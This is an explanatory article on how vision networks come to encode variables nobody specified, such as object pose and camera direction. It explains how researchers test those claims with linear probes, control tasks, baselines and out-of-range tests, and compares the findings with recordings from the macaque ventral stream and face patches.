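# Variables that vision networks learn without being told to, and how they compare with the brain

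## What does it mean for a network to learn a variable nobody specified?

*View-tolerant face recognition and Hebbian learning imply mirror-symmetric neural tuning* (Leibo, Liao and colleagues, 2016) described a face-recognition model whose middle stage signalled how far a head had turned from the front, but not whether it had turned left or right. The researchers wanted a model that recognises a face from any angle. According to MIT News' *How the brain recognizes faces*, nobody built in the signal for the angle, and it emerged during training.

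Other image-processing networks carry such quantities too. A network trained only to name objects, match pictures with captions or fill in missing parts of pictures may also carry information about an object's pose, its size or the direction of the camera. Neuroscientists find comparable signals in the visual cortex of monkeys. Researchers in both machine learning and neuroscience use the word "represents" for claims of very different strength, so the definitions have to come first.

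### Vision networks and how they learn

A vision network takes in an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each made up of units. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels is 196,608 numbers, three per pixel. In the simplest design, a unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds the products and applies a fixed nonlinear rule to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that image. The activations of one layer are the inputs to the next, and the last layer gives the output, such as a score for each of a thousand object names.

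The weights start out random. Training gradually changes them to improve an objective, a single quantity such as how accurately the network names objects. AlexNet, an eight-layer network that led the main image-recognition contest of 2012, learned from 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*. Its designers chose the layers, the images and the objective, but nobody chose what a given unit in the middle layers would respond to.

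AlexNet is a convolutional network. It applies the same small filters at every place in the image and pools neighbouring responses, so a small shift of the object makes little difference. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. An operation called attention then updates each token using information from the others. Many vision transformers have an extra token, the CLS token, which combines information from the whole image.

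Other names refer to the objective rather than the wiring. A self-supervised model learns without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches of a picture. An image-text model learns which caption belongs to which picture. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to pictures, and it can then generate new pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Wiring and objective can be combined fairly freely. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) examined eight models with these three kinds of objective, and the diffusion models alone included three transformers and one largely convolutional network.

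### Latent variables, and what "unprogrammed" excludes

A latent variable is a quantity that helped to produce an image but that the image does not give as a number, such as the object's pose, its distance or the position of the lamp. For *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), Cadieu, Hong and colleagues generated 1,960 test images from 49 three-dimensional objects, using a graphics program that chose each object's position, size and pose at random and placed it against a photograph. The experimenters had a record of every pose, but a network that is shown the images receives only pixels.

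(Pose means how an object is turned relative to the camera, and viewing direction means where the camera looks from. With a single object on an empty background the two cannot come apart. With a table and a window in the picture they can, since the object may turn while the room stays put.)

An unprogrammed variable is a latent variable that a trained network encodes even though its architecture, labels and objective didn't specify it. If the variable is an object's angle, for example, no engineer set units aside for it, no training image was labeled with it, and no part of the objective rewarded the network for getting it right. The clearest candidates are category-irrelevant variables, which are properties that can change without changing what the object is, such as the angle from which a mug is seen.

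A variable can fit this definition even when its origin can be fully explained. Some explanations lie in the training images, where faces are nearly symmetrical and cars are usually upright. The network's design also matters a lot. A convolutional layer applies its filters at each position, so its activations keep a rough map of where things are even before training. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* proposes that symmetrical training objects and pooling over large regions are together enough to produce mirror-symmetric responses in convolutional networks. Leibo and colleagues likewise derived the mirror symmetry in their own model from the symmetry of faces, a particular learning rule and a squaring step.

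In some cases, it is unclear whether a variable was specified. One of the networks that Cadieu and colleagues tested was trained on photographs and their left-right mirror images, with the same labels for both. This procedure doesn't specify head angle, but it pushes the network to treat a left profile like a right one, so the result can hardly be called wholly unprogrammed. Image-text models are a similar case, because some captions contain phrases like "side view".

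### Present, readable, used

"This network represents pose" can mean that the activations contain information about pose, that they contain it in an easily readable form, or that the network uses it to produce its output. Writers often confuse these claims, but the evidence for each is different.

Finding pose information in a late layer shows only that the network has not discarded it, which is worth knowing if the network was trained only to name objects. The pixels of an ordinary photograph already contain the pose in principle, since a person can work it out by looking, and neither training nor any other processing can add to what the pixels contain. The data processing inequality states this formally: for any function *t*, I(*t*(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y), where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the image and Y the pose,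 a late layer *t*(X) can at best preserve the image's information about the pose. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) makes the same point about the brain, where successive areas reformat information about objects but do not create any.

Training can put information into a more usable form. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of an intercepted message that contains the enemy's plans in encrypted form. The message has full mutual information with the plans, but it is useless to a reader who cannot break the code. Decrypting it makes the plans readable without adding any mutual information. They therefore define usable information relative to a family of permitted predictors. The usable information that X provides about Y is the smallest average error (measured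 as log loss) that any predictor in the family can achieve without seeing X, minus the smallest it can achieve when it does see X. If the family contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian spread, the result is, up to a scale factor, R², the share of variance explained. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from one layer to the next.

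The interesting claim about a variable nobody specified is usually that it is linearly decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of the network's activations recovers it on new images. A weighted sum of raw pixels seldom recovers an object's pose, because turning a mug, for example, brightens some pixels and darkens others in a pattern that depends on the mug, its position and the lighting. Researchers test for linear decodability with a probe, a simple predictor trained on the activations while the network stays unchanged.

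The standard for readability is a weighted sum because the next stage can compute one in a single step. DiCarlo and colleagues model the reader as one more neuron, which sums the responses of the population below it and compares the total with a threshold. A unit in the next layer of an artificial network also begins with a weighted sum, so a linearly decodable variable is directly available to it. The standard is still a convention. With more flexible predictors, more variables would count as readable, and with no restriction on the predictor, every variable present in the responses would count.

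A variable can become easier to read from a network's layers even where the training objective does not directly require it. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) found in its experiments that object classes became steadily easier to separate with a linear rule from layer to layer, although training required this only at the last layer. Those classes were in the training labels, but pose is not, so training does not directly require pose to be readable at any layer.

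A probe can show that a variable is readable from a network's activations, but finding out whether the network uses that variable requires changing the activations and observing the output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) tested this in a vision transformer they had trained to count black shapes on a grid. They copied the activations of single tokens from a run on one image into a run on another. In the last layers, a linear probe could read the count from the shapes' tokens with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping those tokens didn't change the network's answer. The probe did poorly on the same kind of token in the middle layers, where a swap could change the answer from one to two. The experiment used one small network and artificial images, and the count was the training label, so this isn't a case of a network learning a variable nobody specified. But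 it does show that a network may not use a variable that a probe can read, and that activations can affect the answer even when a linear probe can read little from them.

### One object turning on a table

A camera films a mug as it turns on a table. The mug's angle, θ, is 0 when the handle points at the camera. A unit that gives the same activation at every θ is invariant to the turn. In symbols, f(Tx) = f(x), where x is the image, T is the turn and f is the unit's response.

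Now suppose a layer has two units whose activations are cos θ and sin θ. Turning the mug by 30° moves this pair of numbers 30° around a circle, wherever the mug started. Such a response is called equivariant because it changes in a way that depends only on the turn. In symbols, f(Tx) = M f(x), where T is the turn and M is the same for every image x. Equivariant activations like these keep the angle, which is lost in the special case of invariance, where M changes nothing.

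Both terms are defined only relative to a particular change. On its own, the cos θ unit responds equally when the handle points 45° to the left and 45° to the right, so it is invariant to mirror reflection, but its activation still varies as the mug turns away from the front. This pattern, called mirror-symmetric tuning, also appears in the middle stage of the face model.

Factorization concerns two variables at once. Suppose we sometimes replace the mug with a teapot and add a third unit that outputs +1 for the mug and −1 for the teapot. Turning the object moves the activity within the plane of the first two units, and swapping it moves the activity along the third axis, perpendicular to that plane. Each variable can therefore be read without knowing the other. In an entangled code, turning the mug would also change the third unit's output, and at some angles the mug would be misread as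 a teapot.

In *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, Lindsey and Issa (2024) score factorization by varying one property, such as pose, and measuring what fraction of the resulting variance in activity lies outside the directions in which the other properties drive it. They score invariance by comparing the total variance the property causes with the variance the others cause. Factorization does not require specialised units. If one rotates the three axes of the mug example, every unit responds to both identity and angle, but the population's directions for identity and angle stay perpendicular. Factorization also differs from linear decodability, which is still possible when the directions are somewhat tilted away from perpendicular. But in Lindsey and Issa's simulation with noisy data and few training examples, a linear classifier did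 worse as the tilt grew.

When a network is trained only to name objects, the objective does not specify how it should represent pose. The network can succeed by becoming invariant to pose or by encoding pose along directions in activation space that do not affect which name it chooses.

### The ventral stream and the face patches

In monkeys and humans, object recognition depends on the ventral stream, a chain of cortical areas. Signals from the eye pass through a relay in the thalamus to area V1 at the back of the brain, then to V2, V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neurons in V1 respond to short line segments of a given orientation, while some at the front of IT respond to whole objects or faces (*Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape*). According to DiCarlo and colleagues, the signal takes roughly 10 milliseconds per area and reaches much of IT about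 100 milliseconds after an image appears.

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which electrodes in the tissue can detect. Cadieu and colleagues implanted arrays of electrodes in two macaques, showed each image for 100 milliseconds and counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after it appeared. They averaged the counts over 47 showings because a neuron's response to the same picture varies. This gave them data from 168 recording sites in IT and 128 in V4. Each site usually picks up several neighbouring cells at once, and under strict criteria they could isolate only 40 single neurons in each area. For every image, they had a list of firing rates, which has the same form as a list of activations, so the same probe can be applied to both. AlexNet's next-to-last layer provides a complete, noise-free list of 4,096 activations, while the electrodes record a small, noisy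 sample of a very large population of neurons.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow. It covers the whole brain but blurs together great numbers of neurons. *A Cortical Region Consisting Entirely of Face-Selective Cells* (Tsao, Freiwald and colleagues, 2006) reports that fMRI reveals regions in humans and macaques where blood flow rises more for faces than for other objects. fMRI cannot show which images a single neuron there responds to, so it works well to find the region with fMRI and then examine its cells with electrodes.

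Freiwald and Tsao (2010), in *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System*, proceeded in this way. In macaques, fMRI shows six face patches along the temporal lobe, and they recorded from four of them in two animals, using photographs of 25 people in eight head orientations. The names of the patches give their positions:

| Patch | Position | Typical response to head orientation |
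|---|---|---|
| ML and MF | middle of the temporal lobe | specific to particular views, such as the left profile only |
| AL | further forward, on the side | alike for a view and its mirror image |
| AM | furthest forward, nearer the midline | nearly the same for all views except the back of the head |

The neurons' average response delay rose from 88 milliseconds in ML and MF to 104 in AL and 124 in AM. Freiwald and Tsao took this as a sign that signals pass through the patches in that order, with AL as a relay to AM. But cells in AL and AM kept getting better at telling people apart across views during the response, which suggested to them that signals also circulate within and between patches. Convolutional networks like AlexNet have no such circulation, since they process each image in a single forward pass.

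## How does a probe read a variable out of a network, and when should one believe it?

A probe's score depends on the images, the fitting and the test as well as the network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, which proposed linear probes for vision networks, compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) preferred to think of a probe as a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials. Much of the later argument over probes is about how to separate what the probe learns during fitting from what the network already represents.

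### From images to a decoded angle

The researcher first chooses a variable and obtains images for which its value is known. Suppose the variable is the angle θ of the mug on the turning table. The angle has to vary independently of everything else in the picture. If most of the left-facing mugs stand in warm light, a probe can score well by reading the colour of the light. The researcher can avoid this by drawing each property separately at random, as Cadieu and colleagues did with position, size and pose.

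Random drawing is sometimes not enough. When a camera moves around two objects, their positions in the image shift and reveal the camera's direction. Ding therefore had the renderer adjust the camera's focal length and aim at every step so that the centres of two spheres stayed on the same two pixels.

Next, the researcher runs every image through the network and saves the activations of each layer. Some layers are too large to use whole. The first few layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, have a few million activations each, and a single probe on one of them can take several gigabytes. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* suggests keeping a fixed random subset of the activations, or averaging each filter's responses over the whole image. Averaging discards most of the information about where things are, so it suits probes for object class better than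 probes for position.

If the variable is a category, the probe computes one weighted sum per class and converts the sums into probabilities. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* fitted probes of this kind to ResNet-50, a network trained to name objects in photographs. The probes' error rate in predicting the object's class was 99% at the pixels, 94% after the first of sixteen blocks of layers, and 31% after the last.

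For a continuous variable such as an angle, the usual probe is ridge regression. With 4,096 activations and a few hundred images, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training images perfectly, and most of them fail on new images. Ridge regression therefore penalises large weights. If hᵢ is the list of activations for image i and yᵢ is the true value, it chooses the weights W and offset b that minimise

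Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − (W hᵢ + b)‖² + λ ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared prediction error, summed over the training images. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher sets. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares, which *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) used to read the positions of objects from a language model's activations. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the probe's prediction approaches the average of the training values.

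For any λ above zero there is exactly one best set of weights, and a formula gives it directly. Let H hold the activations and Y the true values, one image per row, with the averages subtracted. Then

Wᵀ = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ HᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. Two researchers with the same data and the same λ will always get the same probe.

Finally, the researcher tests the probe on objects or scenes that were not used to fit it. New views of the same scenes are too easy a test, because a probe can rely on quirks of a particular scene. Ding split 48 scenes into 33 for fitting, 7 for choosing the layer and λ, and 8 for testing, and kept all views of a scene in the same group. Trying dozens of layers on the test scenes and reporting the best one would inflate the score, so the layer has to be chosen on separate scenes. Ding estimated the margins of error by resampling the 8 test scenes rather than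 individual images, because views of the same scene are not independent evidence.

The score is often the held-out R²,

R² = 1 − Σ ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ ‖y − ȳ‖²

where the sums run over the test images, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the mean. A probe that always guesses the mean scores 0.

### Why an angle takes two numbers

The directions 359° and 1° are only 2° apart, but the numbers differ by 358. The activations change smoothly as the mug completes a full turn, so a weighted sum of them cannot jump from 359 to 0. Near that point, a probe fitted to raw degrees tends to output something in between, such as 180, which is the opposite direction.

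Researchers therefore fit the probe to cos θ and sin θ, which both change smoothly as the mug turns through a full circle. The function atan2 then converts the two predicted numbers back into an angle. Unlike an ordinary arctangent, it uses the signs of the sine and cosine as well as their ratio, so it distinguishes opposite directions, which have the same ratio.

In an example with invented numbers, the mug's true angle is 30°, so the targets are cos 30° = 0.87 and sin 30° = 0.50. The probe outputs (0.80, 0.52). The decoded angle is atan2(0.52, 0.80) = 33°, so the error is 3°. The predicted point lies slightly inside the circle, 0.95 from the centre, but atan2 ignores this distance. Errors are measured the short way round the circle, so random guessing averages an error of 90°. An average above 90° means the predictions are systematically reversed.

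Now suppose a layer carries only cos θ, which makes it mirror-symmetric. The probe must give the same output whether the mug's handle is 30° to the left or 30° to the right. It can predict the cosine perfectly, but if left and right are equally common, its best prediction for the sine is the average of +0.50 and −0.50, which is 0. It therefore outputs (0.87, 0) and decodes 0° in both cases, an error of 30°. For turns of 150° either way, it decodes 180°, again an error of 30°.

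Over a full circle, the average error of this probe is 45°, compared with 90° for chance. The layer carries perfect information about how far the mug has turned from the front and none about which way it has turned. The average error alone could be mistaken for evidence of a rough sense of direction, so the two numbers should be scored separately. R² is 1 for the cosine and 0 for the sine. A more powerful probe would not help, since the left and right views produce the same activations.

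The choice of images can also hide the problem. If every image showed a turn between 0° and 90° to the right, the sine would fall as the cosine rose, and a linear probe given only the cosine would explain about 84% of the variance in the sine. The probe would seem to read the whole angle. A test for the mirror-symmetric tuning of the face patches therefore needs both left and right views.

### Predicting the activations from the variable

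A probe can read a variable accurately even if the variable accounts for very little of a layer's activity. If two units out of a thousand carry the mug's angle and the rest respond to texture, fitting the probe puts nearly all the weight on those two. To find out how much of the activity the angle explains, researchers run the regression in reverse and predict the activations from the variable. Neuroscientists call this reversed regression an encoding model and an ordinary probe a decoding model.

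Decoding can also be reversed, by predicting a layer's activity from a description of what it represents. This is useful for comparing two candidate descriptions. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) point out in *Probing artificial neural networks* that both may be equally decodable, but the one that explains more of the activity is probably closer to what the system represents.

It also gives a way to ask how a network lays a variable out. Ding fitted the equation

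h̃(α) ≈ W u(α), with u(α) = (cos α, sin α)

where α is the viewing direction and h̃ is the layer's activity after subtracting its average over one path of the camera. W has two columns, which define a plane in the space of possible activity patterns. A good fit means that as the camera circles the scene, the activity moves around in that plane.

Finding such a plane for a single scene would mean little, because activity that varies smoothly and repeats after a full turn usually has a part that follows the sine and cosine. Ding's test was stricter because the same W had to work for every scene, including those left out of the fitting. The two directions of regression can also give different results. In Ding's comparison, two of the models with the most accurate decoders had relatively weak planes.

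A unit can have a large weight in the decoder without carrying information about the variable, so inspecting the weights cannot replace the reverse regression. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) gives an example with two fMRI measurements. One contains a signal plus noise, and the other contains only the same noise. The second measurement carries no information about the stimulus on its own, but the best decoder gives it a large negative weight because subtracting it cancels the noise in the first.

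Representational similarity analysis compares distances between images, without fitting any weights. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) developed it in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, partly because nobody knows which unit of a model should correspond to which recording channel in a brain. For every pair of images, the researcher calculates how much the two activity patterns differ and puts the results in a table. A second table contains the distances for the same pairs measured in a brain area or another layer, or predicted by a hypothesis. The correlation between the two tables measures how similar the representations are.

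*Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* compared two kinds of human brain recording with the layers of a convolutional network, using 24 object conditions, which give 276 pairs. If the hypothesis is about an angle, the distances have to wrap around, as they do for a probe's coordinates. The orientation of a line repeats every 180°, so *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding* treats a line at 22.5° as equally far from lines at 67.5° and 157.5°.

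Standard similarity analysis has no weights to fit, so it cannot overfit them, but it is less sensitive to minor variables. According to *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014), the table of distances captures which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it de-emphasises. A variable carried by two units in a thousand would hardly change the distances, although a linear probe could read it perfectly.

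### A probe that computes the answer itself

A flexible enough probe can read any variable present in a layer, so its accuracy may come mostly from what the probe has learned rather than from the layer.

Hewitt and Liang devised a test for this, using ELMo, a language model. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word in a sentence, choosing among 45 tags. For comparison they made a control task, in which they gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Nothing about English predicts these tags, so a probe can succeed only by working out which word it has been given and memorising the tag. They defined

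selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger non-linear probe gained a tenth of a percentage point on the real task, but it also memorised random tags very well. Shrinking its hidden layer reduced the memorising with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a common precaution that switches off random units during training, did not reliably help.

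Low selectivity can reflect the layer as well as the probe, because the control task requires the probe to identify the word, and some layers make this easier than others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that random labels do not isolate the probe's contribution for this reason. Its own method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective method compared, though other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang used this dependence on the layer to compare two layers of ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on the word's identity.

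Control tasks do not transfer easily to images. They work for language because words recur, so a random label memorised for a word in training is useful in the test. If every test image is new, a random label memorised for a training image is useless. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) raises a similar problem for properties of whole sentences. A closer equivalent in vision would be to give each object a random number and test the probe on new views of the same objects.

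Shuffling the labels across images is still a useful check for a different fault. A probe fitted to shuffled labels should fail on the test images, and if it succeeds, information has leaked from the training set into the test set. Ding shuffled the viewing directions 100 times and got an average R² of 0.000. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses the comparison to score probes for continuous variables. The score is one minus the ratio of the probe's error to its error on shuffled targets. An error of 5° on the real targets and 90° on shuffled ones would give a score of 0.94.

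### What was readable before training

A probe can succeed even if training did not produce the variable. A linear probe might already be able to read the variable from the pixels, or the network's architecture might make this possible before any learning. To check, researchers fit the same kind of probe to the input and to a copy of the network with random weights.

Random weights can make a variable easier for a linear probe to read. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* put probes into a small convolutional network for handwritten digits before training. The probes' error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in the random layers, with the biggest drop at the first step that replaces negative values with zero. Many random combinations of pixels, passed through a non-linear rule, give a linear probe more useful features than the pixels themselves do.

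Hewitt and Liang used probes to identify parts of speech from the layers of ELMo, a language model. A probe on an untrained version of the upper layers was 96.3% accurate, and one on the trained second layer was 96.6% accurate. Selectivity differed more, rising from 20.6 to 31.4 with training, which suggests that the probe on the trained layer depended less on recognising individual words.

The input and an untrained copy of the network serve as baselines that rule out different explanations for a probe's success. In one of Ding's models, a probe on the input had an average error of 28.9° in viewing direction, compared with 4.6° at an early layer, so the model's processing had made the direction much easier to read. Attributing that improvement to training also requires a comparison with the untrained copy. This comparison matters most for object position, which even an untrained convolutional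 network roughly preserves. If the probe reads position equally well from the untrained network, the architecture explains the result.

### Cues that accompany the variable

A probe may succeed by reading something that changes along with the variable. When a mug turns, for example, its shadow changes shape, so a probe could predict the mug's angle from a network that encoded only the shadow's shape.

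The best remedy is to hold a cue constant, as Ding did with the positions of the spheres. Some cues cannot be held constant because they are part of how the variable affects the image, but the researcher can measure them and train a separate predictor on the measurements. Ding gave a small non-linear predictor the outlines of the spheres and their shadows. On familiar camera paths, its average error was 3.6°, compared with 4.6° for the probe on the network. The probe's accuracy on those images is therefore not evidence that the network carries information beyond these measurements.

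Another approach is to build the suspected cue into a control task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on the internal states of language models as they reasoned in steps. The probes predicted which states would succeed when patched (copied into another run of the model). States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by reading how early a state was.

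The study tested for this with two controls. One gave all states at the same position a single random label, so that only position could help. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so that labels were related to states only through position. The real probes beat the second control for all 50 combinations in the main results, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The same design would work in vision, for instance by shuffling angles only among images with the same shadow size.

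### Testing outside the range used for fitting

Kriegeskorte and Douglas use a simple case to show how much the choice of test images matters. A decoder learns from recorded brain activity to tell one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog. If it works on new recordings for the same two pictures, the activity contains information about the pictures. But this would be true even of the retina, where any two different pictures produce different activity. To claim that an area separates cats from dogs, one has to test the decoder on pictures of other cats and dogs. Testing it on artificial images that contain only some features, such as the shape of the ears, could show which features it relies on.

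For a continuous variable such as angle, testing a probe on new objects is still not enough if their angles come from the same narrow range used to fit it. Suppose the network encodes only how far a mug's handle sticks out to the side, which is proportional to the sine of the mug's angle. Between 0° and 60° this distance grows steadily with the angle, so a probe fitted to that range will work well there, even on new mugs. But the handle sticks out equally far at 60° and 120°, so the probe will output 60° for a mug at 120°. Tests within the fitted range will miss this failure because it appears only outside that range.

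Ding applied this logic to camera positions, fitting the probes on circular paths and testing them on elliptical ones, some of which went where no training camera had been. Ding counted a test camera as inside the training range if its distance from the nearest training camera was less than a quarter of the distance between the spheres, and as outside if it was at least half. Inside the range, the predictor that used measured outlines and shadows looked as good as the networks, with an average error of 2.4°. Outside it, the predictor's average error was 63.4°, while probes on seven of the eight vision models stayed below 9°.

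Such a test provides evidence about the probe and the format of the activations, but it does not show that the network can handle unfamiliar views, since the network's original training images may have included many similar ones. In Ding's images, the cameras outside the range also had heights that no training camera had at a similar direction, so a failure there could come from either change.

A probe can fail outside the range of angles it was fitted on even when the layer encodes the angle. Two directions in the layer's activity may both follow the angle within that range, but only one may follow it beyond, and the fit may select the other. Success outside the range is therefore stronger evidence that the layer encodes the angle than failure is that it doesn't, particularly when predictors based on the obvious cues fail on the same images. After a failure, refitting on a wider range would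 show whether a reliable direction exists.

### Linear or non-linear probes?

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be, and Belinkov reviews both sides. Some researchers prefer linear probes because a more complex one may construct features that the network does not use. But Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that the most powerful probe available gives the best estimate of how much information a layer has about a property.

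Their argument is correct for mutual information, but by that measure no layer can carry more information about a variable than the pixels do, which makes layers hard to compare. Ivanova and colleagues note that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". An object's identity can in principle be decoded from the retina, although the retina does not recognise objects.

But a linear probe can miss information. Ivanova and colleagues point out that most transformations between a network's layers are non-linear, as are many computations in the branches of a single neuron. The next stage may therefore be able to use information that no weighted sum can recover. This may matter in a task Hewitt and Liang tested, predicting which word in a sentence another word depends on. The simplest probe reached 89.0% accuracy and a non-linear one 92.3%, although the non-linear probe also did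 better on the control task.

Vision networks differ in how much a linear probe misses. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) compared linear probes with probes that had two hidden layers. In a ResNet-50 trained with object labels, when the images covered 93% of the possible combinations of properties, the linear probes reached 79% accuracy and the deeper probes 82%. In the same architecture trained with DINO, a self-supervised method, the linear probes reached 80% and the deeper probes 92%. A researcher using only linear probes would have concluded that the two networks were about equally informative.

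More flexible probes need more data, however. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared probes for social bias in language models across 72 settings with 300 examples each. The non-linear probes were usually slightly worse than the linear one, and a small neural network gave a noticeable gain in only 4 settings. Sets of rendered scenes are often a similar size, so a non-linear probe that performs poorly on them may have had too few examples.

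A result about molecules shows how easily a strong probe can mislead. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) took the activations of networks that model molecules and subtracted everything that a linear rule could predict from the mix of atoms. It then probed what was left for average atomic mass, which depends only on that mix. Ridge regression, a linear method, scored an R² of about zero, while gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, scored between 0.68 and 0.95. Based on these scores, the paper recommends linear probes. The subtraction had removed only the linear traces of the mix, and the trees recovered the mass from the nonlinear traces that remained. It would be a mistake to take their high score as evidence that the leftover activity was about something other than the mix of atoms.

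Testing on new data does not solve this problem. Researchers sometimes try to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm by finding a map from its activations to the algorithm's steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under mild conditions every algorithm fits every network. In its experiments, the fit was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights, and the maps still worked on unseen examples.

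Still, the choice of probe often doesn't change the conclusion. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that non-linear probes raised accuracy for both of its example models, but did not change which model was better or in which layers accuracy rose and fell. Belinkov mentions earlier studies with the same pattern, but warns that a ranking by selectivity can differ from a ranking by accuracy.

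Researchers can also weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A complicated probe makes the message longer, so a variable counts as easy to extract only if a simple rule recovers it. Pimentel and colleagues later suggested reporting accuracy for a range of probes, from simple to complex.

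Ivanova and colleagues argue that the right probe depends on the question. Testing whether a variable that nobody specified is linearly decodable requires a linear probe. A non-linear probe is also worth running, provided the same probe is run on the pixels and on the untrained network. If it does much better on the trained network than on either of these, training has made the variable easier to extract, even if a linear probe cannot read it. If it does equally well on all three, the probe itself is probably doing most of the computation needed to extract the variable.

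Both kinds of probe need labels, so they can find only variables that a researcher has already thought of. Belinkov also discusses this limitation.

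## How can researchers find variables they did not think to look for?

Some methods start from the network rather than from a labelled variable. The researcher picks a unit, or a direction in a layer's activity, works out what excites it, and then names it. This can reveal variables that nobody had thought to label, but the researcher may name them incorrectly.

### Collecting the images that excite a unit

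The simplest method comes from visual neuroscience. The researcher runs a large collection of images through the network, ranks them by how strongly they activate one unit, and looks for what the top images share.

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) applied this method to a network with AlexNet's architecture that had learned to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery. Its 2.4 million training images had scene labels but no object labels. For each unit, the researchers ranked a separate set of 200,000 images by how strongly they activated it. To find which part of each top image excited the unit, they covered a patch of 11 by 11 pixels at about 5,000 places in the image and recorded how the activation changed. Online workers then saw the relevant parts of the top 60 images, described the common theme in their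 own words and marked the images that did not fit.

For about 60% of the units in each layer, more than three quarters of the images fitted the theme. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 15 responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps, with each lamp unit responding to a particular type of lamp. Another 115 detected no object, though Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that these units represented textures or parts of objects. The network still had more object detectors than one with the same architecture trained with object labels.

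The number of units for an object correlated moderately with how common the object was in photographs of scenes (0.54), and much more strongly with how often it was the most useful object for telling scenes apart (0.84). These objects were unlabelled but clearly relevant to the objective, since a bed is excellent evidence of a bedroom. That makes them an easier case than pose, which is little help in naming an object.

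The images that activate a unit most strongly can mislead researchers about what it detects. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied unit 3b:379 in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies objects. Many of the images that activated the unit most were of clocks, but it responds to curves, and clocks have clear ones. The researchers therefore sampled images from the whole range of activations, and one researcher sorted over 800 of the images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit.

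The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves of the right orientation. But strong activations are rare, and when the researchers weighted each image by how much it contributed to the unit's average output, clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of that output. They attribute the rest to misfires and labelling errors. After hundreds of images, the labeller had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was really there.

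### Synthesising an image

Feature visualisation removes the dependence on whatever photographs are at hand. The researcher starts from noise and calculates, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the unit's activation. Each pixel then moves a small step in the better direction, and the process repeats many times. In symbols, with a(x) for the unit's activation on image x and η for the step size, each round computes

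x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

Optimizing an image to activate a curve unit always produced a picture of curves, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded variety. The picture contains only what raised the activation, so things that merely appear alongside curves, such as the numerals on a clock, should be absent. However, the method shows only what activates a unit most strongly, so it could miss a second, weaker preference.

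*Curve Detectors* therefore also used artificial curves that varied in orientation and curvature. Some simple drawings raised activations to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The layer had ten such units, each with its own preferred orientation. When the researchers rotated a photograph of a curve, one unit's response gradually faded as the next unit began to respond. Together the ten units encode the orientation of a curve, although InceptionV1's training labels named only objects. However, barely visible changes to a drawing could shift a unit's activation by several standard deviations.

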